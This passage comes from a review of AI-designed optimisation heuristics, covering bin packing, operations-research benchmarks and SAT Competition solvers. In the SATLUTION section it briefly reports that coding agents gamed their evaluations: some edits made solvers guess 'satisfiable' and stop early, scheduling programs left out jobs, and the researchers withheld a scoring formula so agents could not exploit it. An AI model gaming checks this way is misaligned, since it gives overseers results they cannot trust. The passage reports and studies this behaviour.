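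They also worked through a tiny case by hand, with bins of capacity 6 and items of size 2 or 3. Two 3s or three 2s fill a bin exactly, but a 2 and a 3 together leave one unit that no item can use. Their solution never mixes the sizes and opens a new bin instead. This is the two-threshold rule with a = 0 and b = 2, and it packs almost perfectly, while Best Fit reaches only 92.3 percent. In the larger evolved tables, they found low scores for choices that would leave a small gap, and they gave the same explanation as everyone since, that the space would be unusable.

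*CHAMP* (Asta, Özcan and Parkes, 2016) extended the method to ten uniform distributions, and the evolved tables beat Best Fit on all ten. One of these distributions, with items of 20 to 100 and bins of 150, is exactly c12's. The paper also described the weakness on short lists, which it called the horizon effect. In one test, with bins of capacity 9 and items of 1 to 9, Best Fit beat the evolved table at 50 items but lost to it on very long lists.

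A year later came a rule built much like c12. Drake, Swan and colleagues, in *Sparse, Continuous Policy Representations for Uniform Online Bin Packing*, made the score depend only on the gap, as c12 does, and drew it as a curve through 15 points. A standard numerical optimiser moved the points, with at most 7,500 evaluations per run. They trained on 10 lists of 100,000 items and tested on 100 new ones. These are the average fillings on c12's distribution:

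| Method | Average filling of the bins |
|---|---|
| Best Fit | 95.82% |
| Evolved score tables | 97.63 to 98.22% |
| Curves of five kinds | 98.89 to 99.26% |

The best curve used about 3.5 percent fewer bins than Best Fit, so by 2017 an ordinary optimiser had clearly beaten Best Fit on this distribution with a rule of the same form, without any language model. The same kind of curve did worse than Best Fit on some other distributions. c12 saves about 2.4 percent on the public lists of 1,000 items, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because savings of this kind grow with the length of the list and the curve was tested on lists a hundred times longer.

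FunSearch's advantage over this work is that its users did not have to decide that the score should be a table or a curve, and that it returned a short program instead of 15 numbers or a few thousand. Özcan, Parkes and their collaborators tested only uniform sizes, so c14 may well have been the first published rule to exploit the Weibull distribution.

### Is it a "mathematical discovery"?

Part of this dispute is about what the *Nature* paper claims. Its title refers to mathematical discoveries, and Herrmann and Pallez take that to include bin packing. The abstract makes a narrower claim, which is correct. In it, Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe discoveries on open problems in connection with cap sets, and present bin packing as a sign of the method's generality, with new heuristics that improve on widely used baselines.

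The paper also describes the two distributions as well studied, citing a public benchmark library and a set of Weibull benchmarks, among others. The library's lists are familiar, but as Özcan and Parkes observe, their designers meant them for offline packing, where the whole list is known in advance. The paper argues that beating the best known results on an open problem is a clear sign that an idea is new and was not retrieved from the model's training data. This argument works for the cap set of 512 points, but for bin packing it would require Best Fit to be the best known method, and on the uniform lists it was not. In January 2024, Davis had written that he could not determine whether First Fit and Best Fit were the state of the art.

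Herrmann and Pallez suggest that the literature is missing because nobody thought these lists important enough to study, or because someone solved them and found the answer too simple to publish. The earlier papers on uniform sizes, which neither side of the dispute cites, weaken that explanation because they show that people did study the problem and publish.

They concede that FunSearch may have helped them find their own rule by showing that something better than Best Fit existed, and that knowing this in advance is a major advantage. They regard this as informed exploration, not insight on the model's part. They also acknowledge that their study followed the process Romera-Paredes and colleagues had in mind, in which the system proposes a program and researchers look for useful features in it.

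That is hard to reconcile with their verdict. They call an idea scientifically interesting if it explains why a method works, if people can communicate it without the code, and if it can guide the design of new methods. The idea in c12 seems to meet all three conditions, since their own rule came out of it. But it isn't new, and the work from 2011 to 2017 is a stronger objection than anything in their paper.

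Herrmann and Pallez also report that 744 papers had cited FunSearch by October 2025, and only 91 of those mentioned bin packing. They found none that built on the evolved heuristics, rather than evolving new ones or testing the old ones. This fits their complaint that few people learned anything from c14, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the idea, because running a new search is often easier than studying an old program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

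To accept a discovery as convincing, Herrmann and Pallez would want a clear improvement on the best published result for an established problem. The evolved packing rules don't meet that standard. VRPAgent's narrow lead over SISRs on delivery routes comes closer, because both the problem and the baseline are well established.

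## How often do models succeed across many problems?

The success rate varies widely from test to test, even for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, matched or beat the best earlier methods on nearly every instance in ten well-specified classes of problem. In another test, researchers described 180 problems from published papers in plain prose. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs matched a commercial solver on only 22 percent of the large instances, and the best model's programs did so on 39 percent. Models from 2025 did well against experts who had half an hour per problem, but much worse against specialised tools.

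### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

*CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 36 types of problem, including packing, cutting, scheduling, routing and choosing sites for warehouses. Most of the problems came from OR-Library, an archive of test instances that researchers have built up over more than 30 years. For each problem, the model received a written description and some development instances, and had to return a complete Python program, which had ten seconds on one processor for each test instance.

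The score for an instance is the ratio between the program's result and the best known result, arranged so that it never exceeds 1. A route 25 percent longer than the best known one scores 0.8. A crash, a timeout or an invalid solution scores 0. (A solution that beats the best known one also scores slightly below 1, so the measure penalises a new record.)

| Method | Average score | Instances within 1% of the best known result | Problems with every instance valid |
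|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, up to 30 minutes per problem | 0.80 | 39% | 22 of 36 |
| FunSearch with o3-mini | 0.84 | 43% | 18 of 36 |
| Repeated refinement with o3-mini | 0.84 | 45% | 20 of 36 |
| Best single answer (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.65 | 22% | 13 of 36 |
| Gurobi | 0.32 | 19% | 9 of 36 |

In repeated refinement, the model keeps revising its best program so far. This method and FunSearch could each try 64 programs on the development instances. Refinement beat the experts on 25 of the 36 problems. The experts were Sun and colleagues themselves, who spent at most 30 minutes on each problem and could use search engines and AI tools. Beating them shows that a model can save a specialist some work, but beating the best published methods is much harder. The programs surpassed the best known solutions on three problems. Gurobi's low score is probably due mostly to the ten-second limit.

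The winning programs used standard techniques. On the travelling salesman problem, o3-mini first made its code faster, then added random changes to escape poor routes, and finally used simulated annealing. This long-established method sometimes accepts a worse solution in order to find a better one.

*HeuriGym* (2025) covers nine problems from chip design, compilers, biology and logistics that models are less likely to have memorised. It excludes any problem on which a single paper had 1,000 citations or more. The baseline for each problem is usually a specialised heuristic with the best published results. The score combines yield (Y), the share of instances for which the program finds a valid solution, and quality (Q), which compares those solutions' objective values with the baseline's and is capped at 1.

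$$\text{score} = \frac{2QY}{Q+Y}$$

The expert method scores 1 by definition. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.62 after up to ten rounds of feedback, and o4-mini scored about 0.6. A model that equalled the expert on 45 percent of the instances and failed on the rest would also score 0.62. The score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the solutions were about 60 percent as effective as the expert's, which is how *HeuriGym* interprets it. Invalid solutions accounted for much of the shortfall. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first program found valid solutions for only 20 percent of the instances, and after ten rounds the model had succeeded on only 65 percent. For o4-mini, the figures were 53 and 75 percent.

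EoH, ReEvo and a similar system called HSEvo each scored about 0.45 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is worse than the same model with plain feedback. One likely reason is that these systems don't return error messages to the model. Another is that they were designed for short functions, while solutions to these problems typically need over 300 lines of code. Because quality is capped, the test measures how far models fall short of the experts but not how far they surpass them.

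### Instances with millions of cities

The largest instances that Sun and colleagues used have 11,000 variables, which is small for a specialised solver. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger ones, including a travelling salesman problem with 10 million cities and a graph with 8 million nodes. It compares 16 machine-learning methods with the strongest human-designed solver for each of eight problems, allowing an hour per instance. The solvers include LKH-3 for the travelling salesman problem and HGS for delivery routing. Most of the 16 methods use trained neural networks, but in a few, such as FunSearch and ReEvo, a language model writes the program.

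The human-designed solvers were well ahead on all eight problems. Model-written programs sometimes beat them, but the results varied widely. Feng and colleagues attribute this variation to the models' poor grasp of which known algorithms work well.

The performance of LEHD, a neural network, depended heavily on the choice of instances. Its routes were 0.72 percent worse than the best known on a standard benchmark, where the test instances resemble the training ones. In this test, the gap was 10 percent on the easy instances and 77 percent on the hard ones. A failure counts as a gap of 100 percent, so the last figure may include instances where LEHD returned no route. The language models were also given synthetic development instances, while the test instances came from competitions and public libraries, so the programs they wrote faced a similar mismatch.

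### How newer models do on 180 problems

*FrontierOR* (2026) is the broadest test of models from 2026. Each of its 180 tasks comes from a paper on operations research, the field that studies planning decisions such as routing and scheduling. The model reads a description without formulas and writes a complete program, which may call the solver Gurobi. If the program crashes, the model gets up to five chances to fix it. The program runs on five large instances per task. In a typical task, a large instance has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints.

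For comparison, a human-checked program passes the full mathematical formulation to Gurobi and lets it run for up to an hour. A model succeeds on an instance if its solution is valid, is at most 1 percent worse than Gurobi's, and took no longer to find. The table shows six of the twelve models.

| Model | Released | Valid solution | Valid and within 1% | Also no slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 69% | 60% | 39% |
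| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 46% | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 34% | 29% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 28% | 22% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 9% | 8% | 4% |

The main difficulty for the models' programs was finding a valid solution. When GPT-5.6 Sol's programs found one, it was within 1 percent of Gurobi's about 85 percent of the time, and Claude Fable 5's figure was similar. In an analysis of the errors, the most common were missing or wrong constraints and output in the wrong format, while weak heuristic search accounted for a small share.

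Gurobi with the full formulation is also a weaker baseline than the algorithms in the source papers, which experts tailored to each problem. The researchers rewrote all 180 algorithms in Python. By the same standard, these algorithms succeeded against Gurobi on 63 percent of the instances. When they replaced Gurobi as the reference, Claude Fable 5's success rate fell from 39 to 22 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 22 to 15 percent. The rewritten versions may be slower than the originals, some of which used other programming languages or special solver features.

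Feedback helped a lot on the 50 hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol started from the best model's first programs and had 20 attempts per task to improve them. On four held-out instances per task, the success rate rose from 51 percent to between 76 and 78 percent with three different search methods, one of which was EoH. The programs succeeded 94 to 98 percent of the time on the one instance that guided the search, so about 20 points of that success did not carry over to the held-out instances. Held-out results got worse on 7 to 10 of the 50 tasks, depending on the method.

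The hard tasks also make the models look better in one respect. Gurobi uses its full hour on nearly all of them, so a program can take almost that long without counting as slower. Claude Fable 5's first programs succeeded more often on the hard tasks than on the whole set, even though they found fewer valid solutions there.

The programs could use Gurobi, a commercial solver, so the results don't show how well models do without one. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) announced a contest on 60 of the 180 problems. It is due to begin in January 2027, and its main track allows only open-source software.

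### The heuristic trap

Asking a model for a fast program can make the program worse. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, call this the heuristic trap. They built a benchmark, CP-SynC-XL, with 100 problems and 4,577 instances. In 58 of the problems the task is to find any valid arrangement, and in the other 42 it is to find the best one. Three models each wrote solvers in three forms:

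- a plain Python program that does its own search
- a Python program that passes the variables and constraints to CP-SAT, the constraint solver in Google's OR-Tools, which then does the search
- a description of the variables and constraints in MiniZinc, a specialised modelling language, for the same solver

The model received two versions of the request, one for a correct solver only and one for a solver that was also efficient. The second version included suggestions of standard techniques, such as tighter bounds and a better search order. In both cases the model could revise its program up to four times. The table gives the share of instances solved correctly within 256 seconds, first for the plain request and then for the efficiency request.

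| Model | Plain Python | Python with CP-SAT | MiniZinc with CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4% → 63.0% | 70.2% → 71.1% | 52.2% → 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% → 64.0% | 71.6% → 72.2% | 54.4% → 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1% → 29.5% | 43.9% → 36.5% | 30.0% → 26.9% |

Asking for speed produced a median speed gain of only 3 to 12 percent. In the two Python forms, 40 to 63 percent of the instances that both versions solved took longer with the request.

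Wang and colleagues compared the pairs of programs to see what the models had changed. In plain Python, the models replaced a complete search with a local one in 16 percent of the programs. A local search can stop at a good solution and miss a better one. In the programs that call CP-SAT from Python, the models added limits they had not proved (13.5 percent), gave the solver starting values they had worked out by hand (19.5 percent) or rewrote constraints in a form that weakens its reasoning (4 percent). In MiniZinc, they added constraints to 29 percent of the programs, which sometimes helped the solver and sometimes overwhelmed it. In rare cases, the model guessed the best possible value and told the solver to look only for solutions that reach it.

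An unproved limit can rule out every valid solution. For example, three items of size 80 need three bins of capacity 150, although their total size suggests that two are enough. If the model limits the number of bins to two, the solver will report that no solution exists.

Whether such limits help depends on the model. GPT-5.3-Codex's limits were usually correct, and its programs with them solved 2.8 percentage points more instances on average. DeepSeek-V3.2's limits were often unfounded, and its programs with them solved 6.7 points fewer. Asking for speed made little difference on average for the two stronger models, so it is mainly a risk with weaker models and on individual problems.

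Two features of the test limit how far the result extends. A solution to an optimisation problem counts as correct only if it is optimal, so a heuristic that is always within half a percent of the optimum would fail almost every time. During the revisions, the model was told only whether its program ran in time and returned output in the right format, not whether its answers were correct. A system like FunSearch, whose evaluator scores every solution, would catch many of these mistakes on its training instances, and Wang and colleagues say that their findings do not extend to such systems. They recommend having the model write down the variables, constraints and objective, leaving the search to an established solver, and checking any speed-up separately.

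### One request for a whole class of problems

The most favourable results come from *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, August 2026). Baek gave the model a mathematical description of a class of problems and rough ranges for the numbers in it, and asked for an algorithm. The model could run Python in a sandbox for up to an hour of computing time, without an external solver. Baek did not tune the prompt or give hints about good methods. Baek then froze the algorithm and gave it 30 seconds to produce a solution for each evaluation instance, none of which the model had seen.

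The ten classes fall into three areas. In inventory problems, a shop decides how much to order when deliveries take time. In queueing problems, shared servers are assigned to queues of jobs. In assortment problems, a seller chooses which products to offer. The baseline for each instance is the best method in its source paper, including the optimum where the instance is small enough to solve exactly. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

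| Class | Instances | Average lead over the best earlier method | No worse (to within 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory: unmet demand lost, fixed delivery time | 19 | 1.27% | 95% |
| Inventory: unmet demand lost, random delivery time | 7 | 0.60% | 100% |
| Inventory: two suppliers | 6 | −0.03% | 83% |
| Inventory: one warehouse, ten stores | 2 | 11.21% | 100% |
| Queueing: criss-cross network, 3 queues | 6 | 0.00% | 100% |
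| Queueing: N-model, 2 queues | 1 | 0.00% | 100% |
| Queueing: reentrant line, 6 to 21 queues | 6 | 5.00% | 83% |
| Assortment: limited number of products | 628 | 0.00% | 100% |
| Assortment: products in groups | 971 | 0.00% | 100% |
| Assortment: five linear constraints | 1,794 | 0.00% | 100% |

In every class, the frozen algorithm's average result was either better than the best earlier method's or within 0.1 percent of it. Baek also sent separate requests for individual instances and got similar results. For example, the average lead in the first class was 1.32 percent instead of 1.27 percent.

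Only the assortment problems are plainly combinatorial, since the seller chooses a subset of a finite list. Adding a product can reduce revenue, because a cheap product can take sales from an expensive one. Suppose product A costs 10 and product B costs 4, and each customer is equally likely to buy any product on offer or nothing. Offering only A brings in 5 per customer on average, because half of them buy it. Offering both brings in (10 + 4)/3, or about 4.67.

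In the three assortment classes, GPT-5.6 Sol tied with the best earlier methods, and there was little room to beat them. For products in groups, one earlier method was already within 0.1 percent of a proven upper bound on 911 of the 971 instances. Baek found that all 628 instances in the first assortment class contain just two kinds of product, which differ in their appeal to customers. The best choice always takes the most expensive products of each kind, so finding it only requires trying each combination of how many to offer of each kind. With 100 products of each kind there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations, which a computer can check quickly, so the 628 ties are less impressive than they seem.

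The leads in the other areas partly reflect which methods the source papers had tested. The 11 percent lead in the warehouse class is over a single simple ordering rule, on two instances. In the first inventory class, GPT-5.6 Sol's algorithm orders the quantity

$$q = \min\left\{\bar{q},\ \max\left(0,\ T - \hat{m} - \gamma\sqrt{\hat{v}}\right)\right\}$$

where q̄ is the largest order allowed, T is a target, and m̂ and v̂ are the predicted mean and variance of the stock left when the order arrives. The algorithm chooses T and γ by simulation. With γ = 0, this is a known rule called projected inventory-level control, which the source paper had not included. The model added the last term. In every one of the 19 settings the best γ was negative, so the rule orders a little more when the future stock is less certain. If T is 20, m̂ is 12, the standard deviation is 2 and γ is −0.5, it orders 9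 units instead of 8.

The new term lowered costs by 0.45 percent on average compared with the known rule, so most of the 1.27 percent lead probably comes from the known rule. For the reentrant lines, the model wrote a variant of a policy that Dai and Lin published in 2005, and the original has essentially the same cost once its numbers are tuned. Baek concludes that the model adapted existing ideas well but did not produce a major new principle.

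The approach failed when the class was too broad. Baek also sent a single request covering every queueing network with up to 7 servers and 21 queues, and the model returned a general scoring rule. The rule's costs were 3 to 83 percent above the optimum on the criss-cross networks and 98 percent above it on the N-model, although separate requests for these two classes had reached the optimum almost exactly. These small networks need rules that fit their layout. On the reentrant lines, the general rule ranged from 2.7 percent better to 9.5 percent worse than the baseline, a neural network trained separately for each line. A person therefore still has to divide the problem into suitable classes.

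### Baek's checks

A single request might have been lucky, so Baek repeated each of the ten requests to get ten algorithms per class. Three of the 100 algorithms, all for assortment problems, did not work. The others varied little in performance in most classes. The spread was less than 1.3 percentage points in the two lost-sales classes, but 6.8 in the warehouse class. On the reentrant lines, all ten algorithms beat the neural network on average, by 1.4 to 5.0 percent, so the main result of 5.0 percent was at the top of that range.

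Baek also had the model write its algorithms without a sandbox, so it couldn't run any code. The assortment results barely changed, and the inventory algorithm still beat the best tuned baseline at all six delivery times tested. The queueing results worsened more. The reentrant-line algorithm went from 5.0 percent better than the neural network to 2.4 percent worse, and the N-model algorithm was 9.7 percent above the optimum.

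The sandbox matters less than expected because the finished algorithm can tune itself when it runs. But when the model had to write a policy for a single inventory instance without the sandbox, five of the six policies cost 3.5 to 13 percent more than the best baseline.

The benchmark instances or the earlier papers' results may also have been in the models' training data, so Baek ran the same frozen algorithms on new instances. GPT-5.6 Sol's inventory algorithms beat the best tuned baseline on every new instance. Claude Fable 5's beat it on all the new instances with random delivery times but on only 13 of the 30 with fixed ones. For assortment, Baek generated instances without the two-kinds pattern, and the algorithms from all four models in the study matched the baseline on every one. A simple greedy search also did well on these instances, so that test was fairly easy.

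The new instances make it unlikely that the model had memorised the answers, though there were none for queueing. They do not show whether the model could have written the algorithms without the research literature on these problems. Baek says testing that would require a model trained without that literature.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The studies differ in so many ways that their success rates are not comparable. The table gives the best result from each.

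| Study | Problems | Best model or method | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 36 types | o3-mini, 2025 | Experts with 30 minutes | Ahead on 25 problems |
| *HeuriGym* | 9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Specialised methods | 0.62 against 1 |
| Feng and colleagues | 8, very large | Several methods, 2025 | Best human-designed solvers | Well behind, with occasional wins |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Correct or optimal answer | 72% of instances |
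| *FrontierOR* | 180 | Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Gurobi | 39% of instances |
| Baek | 10 classes | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Best method in the source paper | Equal or better on average in all ten |

Newer models do much better on the same test. Baek compared models on six small inventory instances with known optima. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, wrote an algorithm whose costs were 30 to 79 percent above the optimum. The algorithm from GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was 2 to 3 percent above, and the one from GPT-5.6 Sol was at most 0.14 percent above. Results from early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. The newest models in these tests came out between June and August 2026, so the results do not cover later ones.

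The strength of the baseline accounts for some of the other differences. The 2025 models looked better than experts who had half an hour in one test, but much worse than specialised methods that researchers had refined over years in another. In the test on 180 problems, changing only the reference algorithm cut the best model's success rate by almost half.

Neither factor explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did so well in Baek's study but succeeded on only 22 percent of the instances in *FrontierOR*. Baek's baselines were strong in several problem classes, and some were exact optima. The most likely reason is the type of problem. In Baek's inventory problems, any order up to the maximum is valid, and in the queueing problems, any compatible queue is a valid choice. A program can hardly return an invalid solution, so the model can concentrate on finding a good one. The tasks in *FrontierOR* have thousands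 of interdependent constraints, and missing one can make every solution invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol found valid solutions for only 34 percent of those instances.

Baek also supplied the formulas, whereas models in the larger test had to work them out from prose. This difference seems to matter less. When the researchers gave five models the formulas for 50 tasks, Claude Fable 5's success rate rose from 34 to 44 percent, but the average over the five fell from 29 to 28 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the five.

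Size may matter too. The largest assortment instances in the classes with a single list have 200 products, while a typical large instance in the other test has tens of thousands of variables. But larger problems in these benchmarks also tend to have more complicated constraints, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

Recall of the source papers does not seem to explain much of the success on the 180 problems. Given only the title, Claude Fable 5 could describe specific details of the algorithm in 103 of the papers. But its success rate was 42 percent on the 74 tasks where no model showed such knowledge, slightly higher than on the full set.

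The newest studies let agents test and revise their programs for hours, which should reduce the number of invalid solutions. In *AutoSECO*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write complete travelling salesman solvers in Python, with four hours per solver and no access to LKH or the web. On 77 standard instances with up to 18,512 cities, the routes had an average gap of 0.52 percent. That is far smaller than the 20 percent by which GPT-5.4's one-city-at-a-time rules trailed LKH, but a complete solver has the advantage that it can keep improving its route. Zhu and colleagues also chose the written advice given to the agents based on its results on the same 77 instances, so the gap may be a little larger on others. Exact solvers have already solved these instances and remain ahead on quality.

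In scheduling, agents have beaten commercial solvers on some instances. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) reports that agents using only open-source tools and their own code found schedules better than the best published ones in three families of problems. The agents did best on instances with a structure that a general solver does not exploit. The study covers only one type of problem, and according to the paper, its choice of instances may have favoured the agents.

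## What happens when someone else chooses the test instances?

Many of the wins described so far come from tests in which a heuristic's developers chose the instances and ran the baselines. In a public contest, other people do both. AI-written heuristics have a short but good record in such contests. A satisfiability solver with model-written changes won the main track of the SAT Competition in 2025, and an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a heuristic contest on the site AtCoder in December of that year. In 2026 the SAT Competition moved AI entries into separate sub-tracks, and it is harder to tell how they compared with the best ordinary solvers.

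### How the SAT Competition picks its instances

According to SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, each team in the main track has to submit 20 instances that no earlier contest has used. At least half should be moderately difficult, meaning that MiniSat, an old standard solver, can't solve them within a minute but the team's own solver can within an hour. The organisers then combine the submissions with older instances. For 2026, they published the script for this in March (SAT Competition, 2026), about a month before solvers were due.

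According to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), 184 of that year's 400 instances were new submissions, 116 were older submissions that the contest had not yet used, and 100 came from the Anniversary Track, a collection of instances from past contests. Teams could have practised on those 100, but not on their rivals' new instances. The organisers used at most 20 instances from any participant, or 5 percent of the set, so a team could gain little by submitting instances that suited its own solver.

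All solvers in the main track run on the same kind of machine with the same limits, including 5,000 seconds per instance in both 2025 and 2026. In a research paper, the developers of a new method often install the baseline themselves and may leave it at its default settings. In a contest, each solver is prepared by the people who know it best and want it to win.

The contest also checks every answer. If a solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, it must print values for the variables that make it true. If it reports that no such values exist, it must write a proof, which a separate program checks. A wrong answer disqualifies the solver, and its source code must be available to researchers.

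### Guesses, conflicts and restarts

A satisfiability problem usually consists of a list of clauses, each with several alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Nearly all leading solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which repeatedly guesses a variable's value, works out the consequences and learns from contradictions.

Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not a, or b", "not a, or c", and "not b, or not c". If the solver guesses that a is true, the first two clauses force b and c to be true, which violates the third. The solver traces the conflict to its guess, adds "not a" as a new clause, and continues with a set to false. On a formula with a million variables, learned clauses like this keep the solver from repeating the same failed assignments in other parts of the search.

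Sun, Ye and colleagues, in *AutoSAT* (2026), describe four decisions that CDCL leaves to heuristics:

- Branching heuristics choose the variable to guess next. The best-known family, VSIDS, prefers variables that have recently been involved in conflicts.
- Restart heuristics decide when to drop all current guesses and start again, keeping the learned clauses.
- Reduction heuristics delete learned clauses that seem less useful, because a long list slows everything down.
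- Rephasing heuristics change the values that the solver tries first, which moves the search to a different region.

Unlike a packing rule, these heuristics guide an exact search, so a bad choice makes the solver slower but cannot make its answer wrong, provided the code is otherwise correct. The natural score is therefore running time.

The difficulty is that some runs never finish. SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, an average running time in which each unsolved instance counts as twice the time limit. With N instances, a limit of T seconds and a running time of t_i on instance i, it is

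$$\text{PAR-2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad p_i = \begin{cases} t_i & \text{if solved within } T \\ 2T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A lower PAR-2 is better. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, each unsolved instance counts as 10,000 seconds, so solving one more instance matters far more than being a little faster on the others. In 2025 the winner solved 327 of the 400 instances and had a PAR-2 of 2,265 seconds. The 73 unsolved instances account for 1,825 of those seconds. The winner took about 540 seconds on average on the instances it solved.

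### A model-written function in the 2025 winner

Sun, Ye and colleagues first had language models write a complete CDCL solver, but the results were too simple to compete. They then gave the models EasySAT, an existing solver of only a few hundred lines, and had them rewrite its heuristic functions for each of 19 datasets. The evolved versions beat MiniSat on 12 datasets and Kissat, one of the strongest modern solvers, on four. Both MiniSat and Kissat had tuned parameters in this comparison. The paper, *AutoSAT*, appeared in a journal in July 2026, but its first version dates from early 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

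A large solver was harder to modify because it did not fit into a model's context, the amount of text it can process at once. *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) puts Kissat and a similar solver, CaDiCaL, at over 250,000 tokens, against a typical context of about 200,000. Its system, AutoModSAT, selects one function at a time, has a model rewrite it, and tests the result on a particular dataset.

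The winner of the 2025 contest, AE-Kissat-MAB, also came from changing one main function in a strong solver. In *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, GPT-4.5 to propose new ones and Claude 3.7 to write the code. An evolutionary loop then refined the results over many rounds.

They started from a version of Kissat with a feature that Cherif and colleagues designed in 2021. It switches between two branching heuristics when the solver restarts. It chooses between them with a multi-armed bandit, a method that mostly picks the option with the best results so far but sometimes retries the other. The models rewrote the function that makes this choice. The new version adjusts how often it explores and tracks how much each choice has gained.

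The table gives the official results for the top three in the main track. The figures for unsatisfiable instances in the first two rows, and for satisfiable instances in the third, are differences between published counts.

| Solver | Solved, of 400 | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | PAR-2 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE-Kissat-MAB | 327 | 173 | 154 | 2,265 |
| Kissat-public | 321 | 163 | 158 | 2,423 |
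| Kissat-VSA | 317 | 157 | 160 | 2,478 |

AE-Kissat-MAB won because of its results on satisfiable instances. It solved ten more of them than Kissat-public, with about half the PAR-2 score (716 seconds against 1,397). On unsatisfiable instances, it solved four fewer and was not among the top three.

This is a win under contest conditions, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the models. No solver called simply Kissat-MAB took part, so the results do not show how well the 2021 design would have done without the new function. Ding and colleagues also used the method to make two other entries, one with a new way of raising variables' scores and the other with a new way of rescaling them. Neither reached the overall top three, although the first came third on unsatisfiable instances. The method would look more reliable if all three had won.

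The runner-up, Kissat, was also weaker opposition than it seems. It had dominated the main track in 2024, but Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) write in *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* that they submitted essentially the same version again because they had spent their effort on CaDiCaL. So the evolved solver beat 2024's best program by six instances, and the evolved solver's developers had a year to study that program's code.

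### SATLUTION

SATLUTION let agents edit the whole solver, tens of thousands of lines in hundreds of files. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, started from five solvers that had entered the 2024 contest and used that year's 400 instances as training data. In each cycle, one Claude model planned the changes and another edited the code. The new solver then ran on all 400 instances, which took about an hour on 800 computing nodes. They ran 70 cycles, or roughly 56,000 node-hours.

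Before receiving a score, a new version had to compile and solve 115 easy formulas, then give correct answers, with valid assignments or proofs, on a larger set of known instances. In an early trial of 20 cycles without written rules for the agents, seven versions failed and eight were much slower. Some changes made the solver predict that a formula was satisfiable and stop early, much as some of the scheduling programs in an earlier experiment had reduced lateness by leaving out jobs. Even with the rules, SATLUTION had to discard 11 versions that crashed on some instances, four that failed the correctness checks and nine that were much slower.

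The choice of score also affected what improved. In the early cycles, the main feedback was the number of instances solved, and the solvers improved mostly on unsatisfiable ones. Yu and colleagues withheld PAR-2 for the first 33 cycles to keep the agents from exploiting the scoring formula. Once they added it, progress shifted to satisfiable instances, which carry slightly more weight in the total. AE-Kissat-MAB, which won the contest, was also strong on satisfiable instances.

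By about cycle 50, SATLUTION's solver was ahead of the 2025 winner on the 2024 instances, which is not surprising because it had trained on them. The 2025 instances were a more interesting test because the search had not used them.

| Solver | Solved in the official contest | Solved in the runs by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SATLUTION, three best solvers | Did not compete | 347, 345 and 344 |
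| AE-Kissat-MAB | 327 | 334 |
| Kissat-public | 321 | 331 |

SATLUTION's solvers solved 10 to 13 more instances than the winner and 13 to 16 more than the runner-up. Yu and colleagues describe this as a victory over the contest's human-designed winners, but the first-placed solver also contained model-written code. Kissat-public was the best human-designed solver in the comparison.

The SATLUTION team published in September 2025, after the contest results had come out in August, and ran the test on its own machines. The change of hardware alone let AE-Kissat-MAB solve seven more instances and Kissat-public ten more, which cut the gap between them from six to three. A lead of a few instances can therefore depend on the machine. SATLUTION's lead is larger, and all the solvers ran under the same conditions, so it is probably real.

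The choice of versions is a bigger concern. Contestants must choose which solvers to enter before seeing any results, and each can co-author at most four in the main track. SATLUTION had dozens of working versions, and the paper reports the top three. If Yu and colleagues chose those three by their results on the 2025 instances, the counts are somewhat too high, because the best of many similar solvers on one set of instances is partly lucky. If they chose them by their 2024 scores, the comparison with contest entries is fair in this respect.

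The search produced a better solver, but it is hard to say which of its ideas were new. Yu and colleagues report that the fastest progress came in the first five to ten cycles, partly from combining the strengths of the five starting solvers. The final list of useful techniques includes BreakID, a symmetry-breaking tool that one of those solvers already used. It also includes bandits that control how the solver learns and shortens clauses, and a more compact way of storing clauses in memory. The agents added so much code, over 10,000 lines, that Yu and colleagues could not measure the effect of each idea separately.

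### The AI sub-tracks of 2026

For 2026, the organisers created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in each track. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, these solvers follow the same rules and limits as the others but cannot win the regular prizes. Instead, the best solver of each kind in each track receives its own award. AE-Kissat-MAB could not have won the main prize under these rules.

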